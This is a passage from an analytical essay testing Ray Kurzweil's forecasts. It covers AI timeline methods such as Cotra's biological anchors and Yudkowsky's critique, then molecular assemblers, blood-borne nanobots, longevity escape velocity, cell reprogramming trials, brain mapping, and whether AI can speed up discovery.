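Rahimi wanted simple experiments that would show why techniques work, but he wasn't asking anyone to wait for a complete theory. He was right about batch normalisation. In 2018, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues found that its success had little to do with internal covariate shift. They thought it helped mainly by making the error change more smoothly as the weights change. Engineers had been using a good technique with a wrong explanation, much as Salomon de Caus did with his fountain.

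Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, resembles the Cornish steam engines more than early vaccination. Researchers can run many trials and score them quickly, and for years they published the results, as the mine engineers did. The comparison is weaker for the largest models, because a single training run is very expensive and companies now keep many details secret. It is weaker still for qualities that are hard to score. A developer can see immediately whether a program passes its tests, but may need a long time to learn how the program behaves in a situation that nobody tried.

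### What theory can and can't predict

Deep learning does have some theory. Mathematicians proved in 1989 that a big enough network can approximate any continuous function, although the proof doesn't show that training will find the right weights. In 2018 Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler worked out exactly how extremely wide networks train. But their mathematics applies to a limit in which the network barely changes its internal features, and learning useful features is a large part of why real networks work.

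Older theory suggested that a network with far more weights than examples would memorise the examples and do badly on new ones. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed in 2016 that ordinary image networks could memorise photographs with random labels, yet the same networks did well on new photographs when trained on the real labels. A network's capacity to memorise therefore couldn't explain why it generalises. Researchers now have good explanations of generalisation in some simplified cases, but no accepted explanation for large language models.

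Some theory is useful in practice. Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues showed how to choose the training settings of a large network by tuning a small one. They tuned a model with 40 million weights and used the same settings to train one with 6.7 billion, which did better than a GPT-3 model of that size. OpenAI says it predicted the final error of GPT-4 quite accurately from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

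The DeepMind formula gives the error that a larger model should have, but not when a model will be able to do algebra, which a forecaster also needs to know. Once models have begun to show a skill, developers can often extrapolate it by fitting curves to test scores. They have no theory for predicting which skills will appear at a given size, or whether an untried design will beat the transformer.

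### Forecasting from the size of the brain

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, made the most careful attempt to forecast AI without knowing how it would be designed. In her 2020 report on "biological anchors", she tried to predict when somebody could afford to train an AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Kurzweil had mostly estimated the computing needed to run a brain, while Cotra estimated the computing needed to train a brain-like network, which is usually far more.

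She used several comparisons. If a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations per second and a person takes about 10⁹ seconds (some thirty years) to grow up and get an education, then learning to be an adult takes

10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ operations

At the other extreme, she estimated the total computing done by all the nervous systems that evolved on the way to humans at about 10⁴¹. For the estimates in between, she extrapolated from how much training existing neural networks need. She weighted the estimates, added assumptions about cheaper chips, better algorithms and bigger budgets, and got a median date of around 2050.

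The two extremes differ by a factor of 10¹⁷, or about 56 doublings. At Kurzweil's reported doubling time of sixteen months, cheaper hardware alone would take 75 years to close that gap. His method tolerates a hundredfold error fairly well, but not an error this large. Cotra acknowledged the range and therefore gave a wide spread of dates instead of a single year.

Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021) that the amount of computing a task needs depends on the method, and that nobody yet knew which method would produce human-level AI. A brain doesn't use computation the way a computer program does, he argued, so its total is a poor guide to what the program will need. The roboticist Hans Moravec had used the brain in 1988 to forecast human-level machines for about 2010, and Yudkowsky thought Cotra had repeated his mistake with more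 elaborate arithmetic. Yudkowsky still admitted that his own behaviour suggested he expected human-level AI well before 2050.

Cotra's approach looks better than Yudkowsky allowed in one respect. The transformer already existed when she wrote, and developers got from GPT-3 to systems that write much of their companies' software largely by applying more computing power to transformers. Someone who refused to extrapolate from the methods of 2020, because they expected advanced AI to come from methods not yet known, would not have predicted this progress.

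But in 2022 Cotra moved her median to around 2040, mostly because she now thought less capable systems would be enough. Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems then produced large gains that nobody could have predicted from an estimate of the brain's computing power. By outside estimates, GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, some twenty times Cotra's figure for a human upbringing, and it still couldn't do most people's jobs. This supports Yudkowsky's claim that equal computation doesn't mean equal ability, though it doesn't refute Cotra, who gave her lowest estimate little weight. We can't say whether the decisive method was still missing in 2021 without knowing whether it is missing now.

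### What may still be missing

The French business magazine Alliancy reported in September 2026 that LeCun called large language models "not a viable path" to human intelligence (*For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*). This is consistent with what he told Rahimi. He thinks builders have the wrong design, but he doesn't claim that they need a theory of the mind first. He wants systems that learn from video and other sensory data to predict what will happen in the world, instead of predicting the next word.

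One of his arguments rests on his 2024 estimate that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, some fifty times as much as all the text used to train a large language model. However, most of those bytes are redundant, because a room looks much the same from one second to the next. Also, people blind from birth grow up as intelligent as anyone else.

Another of his arguments is mathematical. If a model has an independent chance e of going wrong at each token, the chance that an answer of n tokens is entirely right is

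(1 − e)ⁿ

Models now often solve problems that take many thousands of tokens. If each token had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, even a 1,000-token answer would have only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of being right. But the errors aren't independent, because a model trained to check its work can notice a mistake and go back to correct it.

The results of autumn 2026 are evidence that the design has not reached its limits. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. The best score by an AI was about 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under standard conditions, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and 99.9% with features that OpenAI had designed to manage the model's working context. The gap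 suggests that the context features were themselves a valuable design idea.

These games aren't the physical world, so LeCun could be right that today's systems will struggle in a kitchen or on a building site. He could also be right about language models in the narrow sense of systems that only predict text. But a system that has spent much of its training earning rewards does more than predict text, and its developers keep adding ideas. So the disagreement is partly about when a long series of additions becomes a new design.

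Forecasters are divided too. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panels in April and May 2026 and published the results in June as *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median expert expected AI to be better than top professionals at nearly all non-physical work in 2050, assuming this happens this century. The institute has said that recent test results suggest its experts are substantially underestimating progress. In July 2026, the Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system, defined differently, was October 2032. Kurzweil's date of 2029 is earlier than both, though no longer eccentric. According to La Nación's *Es científico, trabajó en Google y predice que en 2029 los humanos*, he now thinks 2029 may be too cautious.

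Hardly anyone in this dispute claims that AI must wait for neuroscience. If known methods are sufficient, more money and chips may be enough to reach human-level AI close to Kurzweil's date. If it needs one more design idea as good as the transformer, researchers might find it next month or in twenty years. Forecasters can't tell from the recent pace of improvement whether a new idea is needed, because progress with an existing design can be fast until it stops.

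### Which of Allen and Greaves's premises failed

Allen and Greaves were right that faster hardware wouldn't be enough without software, and that neuroscientists wouldn't explain human thought on Kurzweil's schedule. The complexity brake may well apply to the brain.

They were least accurate about designing a program from scratch, where they denied that progress was exponential. It has been exponential by one of the better measures, from the research group METR, which estimates the length of programming tasks that an AI can complete half the time. That length, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person, doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Developers avoided the brake because they could improve a network without first understanding it.

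Their claim that the builders would first have to understand human thought has failed for conversation, translation, programming and a good deal of mathematics. It hasn't strictly failed for human-level AI, because nobody has shown that such AI exists. A defender could say that the abilities AI still lacks are the ones that require a science of the mind, but critics have said this about earlier abilities too. In 2019 Oren Etzioni, who then ran the AI institute that Allen had founded, said that computers able to read 100 million sentences "only retrieve words", according to Mind Matters' *Is Ray Kurzweil’s Singularity Now Nearer — or Impossible?*.

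Etzioni also gave a warning that remains good advice, against assuming that something is near because we can clearly foresee it. Allen and Greaves's conclusion was about the Singularity in 2045, which Kurzweil says needs nanorobots in people's brains as well as AI. So they could be wrong about how researchers would build AI and still be right about the date.

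## What nanobots, longer lives and copied minds still lack

Kurzweil was still predicting brain nanobots for the 2030s when he spoke at MIT in October 2025, according to MIT News' *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress*. Copying minds, as he imagines it, depends on these nanobots. Longer lives could come without them, but he predicts longer lives soonest, at around 2032.

### The molecular assembler

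The best-known argument about nanobots was about how to manufacture them. Drexler had proposed the molecular assembler, a device that would guide chemical reactions by positioning reactive molecules precisely. Chemists normally mix molecules and rely on random collisions, but an assembler would press one molecule against a chosen spot on the workpiece so that it bonded only there. By repeating this, it could build complicated objects to atomic precision, possibly including another assembler.

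An assembler would have to copy itself to be of much use. Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering the hollow carbon molecules called fullerenes, pointed this out in 2001. Twelve grams of carbon contain about 6 × 10²³ atoms. An assembler that placed a billion atoms per second would need

6 × 10²³ / 10⁹ = 6 × 10¹⁴ seconds

or about 19 million years, to make that much. But if the assembler itself contained a billion atoms, it could make a copy of itself in a second. After a minute of doubling there would be about 10¹⁸ assemblers, and together they could make the twelve grams in under a thousandth of a second.

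Smalley thought none of this would happen. The summary of his article, Scientific American's *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, answers the question of how soon we will see such robots with "never". He had two objections:

- Fat fingers. When an atom bonds to a surface, the atoms around it shift too, so the assembler would have to control perhaps a dozen at once. It would need a finger for each, and because the fingers would also consist of atoms, they wouldn't all fit into so small a space.
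- Sticky fingers. The atom being moved would bond to the finger holding it, and the finger couldn't let go.

Drexler answered in an open letter. *Nanotechnology* (Baum, 2003) includes it with three further letters between the two men. Drexler wrote that he had never proposed such fingers. His assemblers would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms stay bonded to their neighbours and so don't need separate handling. Enzymes and ribosomes, which build the cell's proteins, already do precise chemistry without fingers.

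Smalley replied that the enzymes he knew of work in water, so a machine that relied on them couldn't make silicon, steel or anything else that living things don't make. If Drexler had a kind of enzyme chemistry that worked without water, Smalley wanted to hear about it, since it had "eluded us for centuries".

Drexler replied that he didn't mean enzymes literally. He described a factory in which computer-controlled conveyors bring molecules together, a process he called machine-phase chemistry. Holding the molecules in position would prevent most unwanted reactions, because molecules that shouldn't react would never meet. If a reaction still gave the wrong product, the engineer could change the conditions or build something else. Smalley answered that pushing two molecules together usually gives the wrong reaction. He had never seen a convincing argument that more than a very short list of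 reactions would work reliably.

Drexler was right about the fingers, since Smalley had attacked a design Drexler hadn't proposed. Smalley's claim about water was also weak, because Alexander Klibanov at MIT had shown in the 1980s that many enzymes work in organic solvents containing almost no water. In a 2004 letter quoted in the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, Drexler wrote that none of the scientists he knew of who shared Smalley's conclusions would endorse that argument. But Smalley's question about the length of the list was a good one, and calculations alone couldn't settle it.

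Experiments have since answered a small part of this objection. In 2003 researchers in Osaka used the tip of a microscope to pull a single silicon atom out of a surface and put one back, using only mechanical contact, so atoms don't always stick to the tool that moves them. In 2017 chemists at the University of Manchester made a molecular machine that they could program to produce any one of four versions of a molecule. Neither device comes close to building a copy of itself. A committee of the US National Research Council reviewed the idea in 2006, much as Drexler had asked, and concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast or accurate such manufacturing would be.

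Kurzweil sided with Drexler. In *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly* (2003), he predicted that molecular assembly would provide tools to fight poverty, pollution and disease by the 2020s. As of late 2026, nobody has built a molecular assembler.

Even if Drexler were completely right in his dispute with Smalley, Kurzweil would have only part of what he needs. Drexler told Smalley that his factories would contain no "swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots". The factories might be excellent for making robots for the bloodstream, but somebody would still have to design the robots.

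### Machines small enough for the blood

The nearest things to molecular robots today are folded pieces of DNA. In 2006 Paul Rothemund at the California Institute of Technology showed that about two hundred short strands of DNA would fold a long strand into almost any flat shape if each was designed to stick to particular parts of it. Researchers later made DNA boxes and tubes that open on contact with a particular molecule.

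In 2018 a Chinese and American team loaded such tubes with thrombin, an enzyme that makes blood clot. The tubes, about 19 nanometres wide, opened on contact with a protein found on tumour blood vessels, and the thrombin then blocked the tumour's blood supply. Treated mice with melanoma survived a median of 45 days, compared with about 20 for untreated mice. In 2024 researchers at the Karolinska Institute in Sweden tested a DNA device that exposes a cell-killing pattern of molecules only in slightly acidic surroundings, such as those in a tumour. It reduced tumour growth in mice by up to 70%.

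These devices are easily small enough for a capillary, and they show that a machine in the blood can act on a simple condition. None is yet an approved treatment. They drift with the blood, do one job, and cannot send a signal out of the body.

Robots that carry a computer are still much too big to fit through capillaries, which are 5 to 10 micrometres across. In December 2025, teams led by Marc Miskin at the University of Pennsylvania and David Blaauw at the University of Michigan described light-powered robots that can sense temperature, run a program and swim, but these measure about 200 by 300 by 50 micrometres. Each robot has about 33,000 times the volume of a red blood cell.

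Shrinking the robots is only part of the problem. Each runs on about 75 nanowatts, which sounds tiny. But Kurzweil wants billions of nanobots in the brain, and a billion of these would give off

10⁹ × 75 × 10⁻⁹ = 75 watts

of heat, nearly four times as much as the brain itself. They would also need power in a place that light from outside hardly reaches, and some way to communicate through the skull. Ordinary radio works badly for a device thousands of times smaller than the wavelength. Engineers have tried ultrasound, magnetic fields and infrared light, but nobody has a working design for something the size of a blood cell.

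The best recent evidence for Kurzweil comes from Deblina Sarkar's group at MIT. In November 2025, the group reported attaching microscopic electronic devices to immune cells and injecting them into the blood of mice. The cells crossed the barrier that keeps most substances out of the brain and carried the devices to an inflamed area. When the researchers shone infrared light through the skull, the devices stimulated nearby neurons. It therefore seems possible, at least in mice, to place electrodes in the brain without surgery, which Sam Kean said nobody knew how to do. However, the devices didn't read the neurons' signals, and they went to the inflamed area rather than spreading throughout the cortex.

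Brain interfaces have a measurable trend, but it is too slow to support Kurzweil's forecast for the 2030s. Neuralink's first human implant had 1,024 electrodes, and the human cortex has about 16 billion neurons. Going from 1,024 electrodes to one per neuron would take about 24 doublings. In 2011 Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. At that rate, 24 doublings would take about 170 years, and connecting to only one neuron in a hundred would still take about 120. To reach every neuron by the end of 2039, the number of electrodes would have to double every six or seven months.

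If nanobots are a new paradigm that leaves the old trend behind, as Kurzweil could argue, his date depends on somebody finding that paradigm in time, and the trend in electrodes doesn't establish that anyone will.

Nanobots that communicate with the brain would not require a new law of nature. Their builders mostly lack design ideas, above all for power and communication in a device the size of a blood cell. They also don't know how the immune system would treat billions of foreign objects over many years, or which signals the cortex could use. Today's implants can move a cursor or turn attempted speech into text because a computer learns to interpret the activity of neurons that control muscles. Nobody knows how neurons encode an abstract idea, although a brain might learn to use an unfamiliar signal with practice.

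### The arithmetic of escape velocity

A woman of 60 might expect to live another 25 years. Her remaining life expectancy would fall by roughly one year each year if medicine didn't improve, and by less if it did. The table shows how many more years she could expect to live at 70.

| Remaining life expectancy gained per calendar year | Years left at age 70 |
|---|---|
| None | 15 |
| Four months | About 18 |
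| One year (escape velocity) | 25 |
| Fifteen months | 27.5 |

The second row is Kurzweil's estimate of the best that people manage now.

Aubrey de Grey, a biologist who campaigns for research on rejuvenation, described the same threshold in terms of the risk of dying. In *Escape Velocity* (de Grey, 2004), he notes that at the ages when most people die, the risk rises by about 10% with each year of age. If medicine lowers the risk at every age by a fraction r per year, a person's own risk after t years is roughly

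risk = starting risk × e^((0.10 − r)t)

With r at 2%, her risk still more than doubles in ten years. It stops rising only when r reaches 10%. De Grey argued that medicine wouldn't need to reach that rate all at once. If a first treatment gave people 20 more healthy years, researchers could use that time to develop a better one.

De Grey applied something like the technology-first view to ageing. He listed seven kinds of damage that build up in the body and argued that doctors could repair each without explaining the whole process that causes it. He wrote that the plan could be extended to longer and longer lives "without recourse to further conceptual breakthroughs". He put success in people at least 25 and possibly 100 years away, but thought that with perhaps $100 million a year, researchers would probably triple the remaining lives of middle-aged mice within ten years.

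Researchers haven't come close to trebling the time that mice have left to live. In one of the best results so far, published in 2024, researchers in Singapore and London blocked an inflammatory protein in mice from the age of 75 weeks, and the animals lived about a quarter longer. If untreated mice live to about 120 weeks, the treated mice lived to about 150. Trebling their remaining 45 weeks would have meant living to 210. De Grey can say that he never got the funding he asked for, but his forecast also assumed that researchers already knew most of what remained to be done. Mice are also much easier to study than people.

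### Life expectancy is rising more slowly

In October 2024 the demographer Jay Olshansky and colleagues published an analysis of life expectancy in Hong Kong, the United States and the eight countries where it is highest. *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?*, an article on Lifespan.io, describes the results. Gains in life expectancy had slowed markedly since 1990, and in the United States they had almost stopped even before the pandemic. At present death rates, about 5% of women and 2% of men in these places would live to 100. Hong Kong had the highest shares, at about 13% of women and 4% of men.

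Olshansky and colleagues also calculated that raising women's life expectancy from 88 to 89 would require deaths from all causes to fall by about 20%, and that reaching 110 would require curing or eliminating most major causes of death. They concluded that "radical life extension", meaning a rise in life expectancy of about 0.3 years (3.6 months) per year, was implausible this century. That rate is slightly lower than the one Kurzweil treats as already available to diligent people, and less than a third of the one he expects by 2032.

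Olshansky told TIME (2024) that in 1990 he and his colleagues had predicted the slowdown would come at the beginning of the 21st century.

Gains in life expectancy vary by region. Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues (2026), in *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*, examined 450 regions of Western Europe with about 400 million people. In the 1990s, life expectancy rose by about 100 days a year for men and 72 for women. By 2018–19 the gains had fallen to 55 and 35 days. But the regions where people already lived longest, mostly in Spain, Italy and Switzerland, kept gaining about two and a half months a year for men and one and a half for women. Bonnet and colleagues take this as a sign that lives can still get longer. Even so, men in those regions would need gains nearly five times as large to reach escape velocity.

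Much of the slowdown in life expectancy gains has little to do with ageing research. Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025), in *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, used six methods to forecast life expectancy for people born between 1939 and 2000 in 23 rich countries. For people born between 1900 and 1938, life expectancy in the leading country had risen by 0.46 years with each year of birth. For the later group, they forecast a gain of between 0.22 and 0.29 years, depending on the method. In Switzerland, more than half of the slowdown came from deaths before the age of five, which had already fallen so far that they could fall little further, and only 5% came from people over 60.

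Past trends in life expectancy are therefore a poor guide to whether ageing can be treated. The rapid gains of the 20th century came largely from saving children, so they don't show progress in treating old age. The slowdown doesn't prove that ageing can't be treated either, since doctors have hardly begun to try. The website Fight Aging! makes this point and argues that companies working on the causes of ageing should eventually do much better than medicine that treats the symptoms.

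De Grey agreed with the evidence but called the paper's title appalling. He said the paper had shown that lives won't get much longer without fundamental breakthroughs, but had given no reason to think such breakthroughs were implausible. The paper does say that its limits "are not brick walls". The biologist Steven Austad, who has bet Olshansky that someone born by 2000 will live to 150, said they had always agreed that this would take a breakthrough, probably by the middle of the century, and they disagree only about whether it will come.

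This makes Kurzweil's trend view harder to defend for longevity than for computing, where he can point to a century-long rise. The obvious longevity trend has been flattening, and the people who expect the largest gains say those gains depend on a breakthrough.

National averages include people who smoke or can't afford a doctor, so the rich are a reasonable stand-in for the people Kurzweil is talking about, those most diligent about their health. The economist Raj Chetty and colleagues found that between 2001 and 2014 the life expectancy of the richest 5% of Americans rose by about 2.3 years for men and 2.9 for women, or two to three months a year. They gained much more than the poor did, but far less than twelve months a year.

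### The first reprogrammed cells in people

The most interesting new treatment grew out of a 2006 discovery by the Japanese scientist Shinya Yamanaka, who showed that switching on four genes turns an adult mouse cell back into something like an embryonic cell, which can become any tissue. That would be disastrous in a working organ, where a heart cell has to stay a heart cell. Researchers have therefore tried partial reprogramming, in which they switch on some of the genes for a limited time, hoping to make the cell behave like a younger one without changing its type.

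In 2020 David Sinclair's laboratory at Harvard used three of the four genes in mice. *World-first* (Ledford, 2026) reports that damaged nerve cells in the eye grew back and some of the lost vision returned. Sinclair believes that cells age largely because they lose information about which genes should be on, rather than because of irreversible damage. If he is right, one kind of treatment might help many organs.

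Life Biosciences (2026), a company he co-founded, got permission from American regulators in January 2026 to try the treatment in people. A doctor injects a harmless virus carrying the three genes into the eye of a patient with glaucoma, a disease that destroys the optic nerve. The genes work only while the patient takes an antibiotic, so doctors can switch them off. National Geographic's *Are We on the Brink of Ending Aging?* (2026) describes one such injection, given in April to a man in his early seventies.

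On 8 October Life Biosciences announced results for its first three patients and reported no serious side effects after eight weeks. In two of the patients, at least 28% of the points in a standard visual field test improved by more than 4 decibels, which means they could see lights at those points about two and a half times dimmer than before. The trial's safety board recommended tripling the dose.

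These results are encouraging, but a trial of three patients with no comparison group can't show that the treatment works. Scores on this test vary from visit to visit, and people often improve with practice. James Tsai, a glaucoma specialist who wasn't involved, told Business Insider that the treatment might have improved the signals from surviving cells without regrowing anything.

The step from an eye to a whole body is much larger. The eye is small and enclosed, so a doctor can reach it with one injection, and a mistake there is unlikely to kill the patient. The longevity researcher Matt Kaeberlein told Ledford that the potential for catastrophic side effects is still high, and scientists worry that reprogramming could turn some cells cancerous. The company's chief scientist said it isn't attempting whole-body rejuvenation yet. Pete Williams, who studies the optic nerve, questioned whether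 the treated cells would be younger rather than just healthier.

Cell reprogramming still counts in favour of the technology-first view, because biologists could use it long before they understood it. Yamanaka found his four genes by testing 24 candidates together and removing them one at a time, and biologists are still working out why the combination works.

### Cheap genomes and slow medicine

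DNA sequencing is the best test of Kurzweil's idea that medicine is becoming an information technology, since its price has fallen faster than the price of computing. Reading a human genome cost about $100 million in 2001 and around $100 by the mid-2020s, a millionfold drop that equals about twenty halvings in under twenty-five years.

If knowledge of the body had grown at anything like that rate, the effects should be easy to see. The US Food and Drug Administration's main drug centre approved 24 new drugs in 2001 and 50 in 2024, about twice as many. Jack Scannell and colleagues found that the cost of developing each new drug, adjusted for inflation, doubled about every nine years between 1950 and 2010. Both are crude measures of knowledge, because a drug also has to pass long trials and make money, but a gain in knowledge to match the millionfold fall in the price of data should still show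 up in them. Life expectancy also rose more slowly while that price was falling.

Doctors can know what causes a genetic disease without knowing how to treat it. Vernon Ingram identified the single protein change that causes sickle-cell disease in 1957, but the first gene-editing treatment for it wasn't approved until 2023. Cheap genetic data helped researchers compare many people's genomes and find a gene that switches off the form of haemoglobin babies have before birth. The treatment disables that gene so that the patient makes this form again. Researchers also needed an editing tool, which came from research on how bacteria fight viruses.

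Ageing seems to have many causes, unlike sickle-cell disease, which has one. In 2013 Carlos López-Otín and colleagues published an influential list of nine "hallmarks" of ageing, such as damaged DNA and exhausted stem cells. Ten years later they expanded it to twelve. Allen and Greaves's complexity brake would look like this, although three additions to a list are weak evidence for it. More importantly, nobody knows which hallmarks drive the others, and therefore which ones doctors would have to treat.

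Extending lives therefore requires no new scientific law, but it does require a great deal of knowledge about how the body works as a system, which has grown far more slowly than biological data. Reaching cells safely throughout the body probably also requires a new design idea.

### Mapping brains

Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that the end of the 2030s was a conservative date for uploading a mind. In his 2024 book, he expects nanobots to copy the contents of a living person's brain in the early 2040s. Neuroscientists map brains by cutting dead ones into very thin slices, photographing each slice with an electron microscope, and using software to trace every neuron from one slice to the next.

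In October 2024 the FlyWire group, led from Princeton University, published the first complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain. It contains 139,255 neurons and about 50 million connections. AI did most of the tracing, but hundreds of volunteers and scientists corrected its mistakes, which took an estimated 33 years of combined work.

In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, about the size of a grain of sand. The map includes about 84,000 neurons and 523 million connections, and its images take up 1.6 million gigabytes. Before killing the mouse, the researchers had recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons while it watched videos, so they could compare each cell's activity with its connections. When the map was published, people had fully checked only a small fraction of the neurons.

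| | Neurons | How many times larger the human brain is |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (whole nervous system, 1986) | 302 | 285 million |
| Fruit fly (whole brain, 2024) | 139,255 | 620,000 |
| Mouse (one cubic millimetre of cortex, 2025) | About 84,000 | About 1 million |
| Human | About 86 billion | – |

At the fly's rate, correcting a map of a human brain would take about 20 million years of work (33 × 620,000), though better software is already reducing that. The human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so images as detailed as those of the mouse would fill about 2 × 10²¹ bytes. Both tasks are enormous, but they would use known methods, which get cheaper.

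The worm and fly maps also allow a rough forecast of the kind Kurzweil likes. From the worm to the fly, the largest complete map doubled in size nearly nine times in 38 years, or once every 4.3 years. Getting from the fly to a human takes about 19 more doublings, which would be complete shortly after 2100 at the old rate, or in about 2043 at one doubling a year. Two maps are too few to establish a trend, but Kurzweil's date requires mapping to speed up about fourfold from now on. It also requires scanning the brain inside a living head, where no existing instrument can image individual connections without cutting the brain up.

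### What a wiring diagram leaves out

Research on the roundworm suggests that a wiring diagram may not be enough to copy a mind. The worm has only 302 neurons and its wiring has been public for forty years, yet nobody has a simulation that reproduces everything it does. In 2023 Andrew Leifer's group at Princeton stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time and measured how the others responded. The wiring diagram predicted the responses poorly, partly because neurons also release chemicals that drift to distant cells without following the wires.

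An electron microscope map also generally misses the electrical junctions through which some neurons pass current directly to their neighbours. It cannot provide the other knowledge that Sandberg and Bostrom's plan requires, such as how each type of neuron responds and how connections change with experience.

Results from the fruit fly are more encouraging. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues turned its wiring diagram into a simulation that treated all the neurons as electrically identical, although real neurons differ. When they activated the simulated neurons that taste sugar, the model identified the neurons that make a fly extend its mouthparts to feed. More than 90% of the model's predictions matched experiments on real flies. A simulation can evidently leave out a lot of detail and still get some behaviour right.

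Feeding is largely a built-in reflex, though, and much of the wiring is the same from one fly to another. A copy of a person would have to preserve what makes that person different from other people, and this may depend on the details that Shiu left out. Janne Lappalainen and colleagues modelled the fly's visual system and got realistic activity only after they trained the neurons' unknown properties so that the model could detect motion. That works if the modeller knows what the circuit is for, but nobody could specify the task for most of a human brain.

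Computing power is no longer the main obstacle. In 2025 researchers used the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku to simulate nearly 10 million neurons, about as many as in a mouse's whole cortex. But they had no scan of a whole cortex, so they used statistics to fill in the connections. The simulation therefore behaves something like a generic mouse cortex rather than a particular mouse's.

Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed 312 neuroscientists and published the results in 2025. About 70% agreed that long-term memories depend mainly on the pattern and strength of connections between neurons. If they are right, copying a mind would be more feasible. The neuroscientists' median date for the first emulation of a human brain was 2125, and they expected even a roundworm emulation to take until 2045. Experts' dates should be treated with some caution, and AI has recently advanced faster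 than forecasters expected. Still, the survey's date for a human brain is about eighty years later than Kurzweil's, even though most of the respondents accept the premise about how memories are stored.

### What each forecast is waiting for

| Forecast | Kurzweil's date | New law needed? | Missing system knowledge | Missing design idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanobots that connect the cortex to computers | 2030s | No | How the body treats them for years, and which signals the cortex can use | Power and communication at the size of a blood cell |
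| Longevity escape velocity | About 2032 | No | Which changes drive ageing, and what happens when doctors reverse them | A safe way to treat cells throughout the body |
| Copied minds | Early 2040s | No | Which details of a neuron matter, and how connections change with learning | A way to scan a living brain in full detail |

These technologies don't need new physics, so critics who say they need new fundamental science are wrong if that is what they mean. But forecasters can't use the price of chips or genome sequencing to predict when the missing pieces will be developed.

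Kurzweil expects longevity escape velocity in six years, but the first cellular reprogramming trial has so far treated three people's eyes. He is counting on AI to speed up progress.

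## Whether AI can make the missing discoveries

Kurzweil expects that by 2032 medicine will be adding at least a year to people's life expectancy every year. He expects AI to do most of the work this requires, rather than biologists working at their present pace. If he is right, we can infer little about how long we will have to wait from the number of discoveries still missing, because our experience of how slowly discoveries are made comes from a time when only people could make them.

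### Search and simulation

*How AI Supercharges Drug Research*, an extract from Kurzweil's 2024 book, compares doctors with car mechanics. A mechanic knows every part of a car and can repair almost any wreck, while doctors often use treatments without fully knowing how they work. Kurzweil thinks computers can make medicine as exact as car repair, starting with the search for drugs. In 2020 a program at MIT searched 107 million molecules in hours and picked 23 that might kill dangerous bacteria. The researchers tested the 23 in the laboratory, and eight worked.

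Kurzweil wants computers to take over drug testing too. By his figures, a new drug typically takes ten years and $1.3 to $2.6 billion to reach the market, and only 13.8% of candidates get through human trials to approval. He expects AI to simulate proteins, then cells, then whole organs. In a 2024 essay for The Economist, quoted in Econlib's *Ray Kurzweil on how AI will transform energy, manufacturing and medicine*, he says that whole-body simulations will ultimately replace clinical trials. He concedes that accurate simulations will take "much more laboratory research", but thinks the roadmap is clear.

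Kurzweil's other late forecasts depend on AI in the same way. In his 2024 book, he expects superhuman AI to help engineers build brain-computer interfaces. In an article for Fortune, he predicts that the digital part of a person's thinking will become powerful enough to understand and simulate the biological part, which would allow a backup of the whole mind.

If human-level AI is late, Kurzweil's medical dates will be late as well. He allows three years between human-level AI and longevity escape velocity, so if human-level AI arrives in 2032, as forecasters on Metaculus expected in July 2026, people would reach escape velocity in 2035. The three-year gap is the most doubtful part of his schedule.

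### Kelly's objection

Kevin Kelly thinks that people who expect AI to solve everything quickly are confusing intelligence with work. In *Thinkism*, an essay on his blog The Technium, he uses the title word for the belief that a problem only needs somebody clever enough to think about it. He imagines that a machine smarter than any human appears on 12 February 2045, Kurzweil's 97th birthday, and says that "not much" happens the next day.

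Kelly argues that nobody could work out how cells age by reading everything biologists have published, because they haven't yet made many of the necessary measurements. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. Experiments on living things also take months or years, and greater intelligence doesn't make a cell's metabolism run faster. A simulated cell can run fast, but researchers have to check it against a real one. Kelly (2017) later listed five assumptions about superhuman AI that he thought lacked evidence, including that it could solve most of our problems.

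Kelly underestimates what can be discovered by reading existing research. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some papers reported that fish oil makes blood flow more easily, while others reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome, which cuts off circulation to the fingers, have unusually thick blood. Apparently nobody had connected the two findings. Swanson suggested fish oil as a treatment without doing an experiment, and a small trial later found that it helped some patients. An AI that has read all the medical literature might find thousands of such connections. But doctors had to give people fish oil to learn whether Swanson was right. Kelly's point is that such tests are still necessary, though he accepts that AI will speed up science.

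### More researchers for each step

Economists have found a different obstacle, which is that discoveries seem to take more and more effort. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They defined

research productivity = growth rate / effective number of researchers

and applied it to Moore's law, among other cases. The number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35% a year from 1971 to 2014, but by the end the industry needed about 18 times as many researchers to keep that up. Research productivity had therefore fallen to an eighteenth of its earlier level. Those 43 years contain about 21.5 doublings, and

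18^(1/21.5) ≈ 1.14

so each doubling took about 14% more researchers than the one before. Allen and Greaves's complexity brake was about natural systems, but Bloom and his co-authors measured something very like it in Kurzweil's favourite industry. The chips kept improving on schedule because companies kept hiring.

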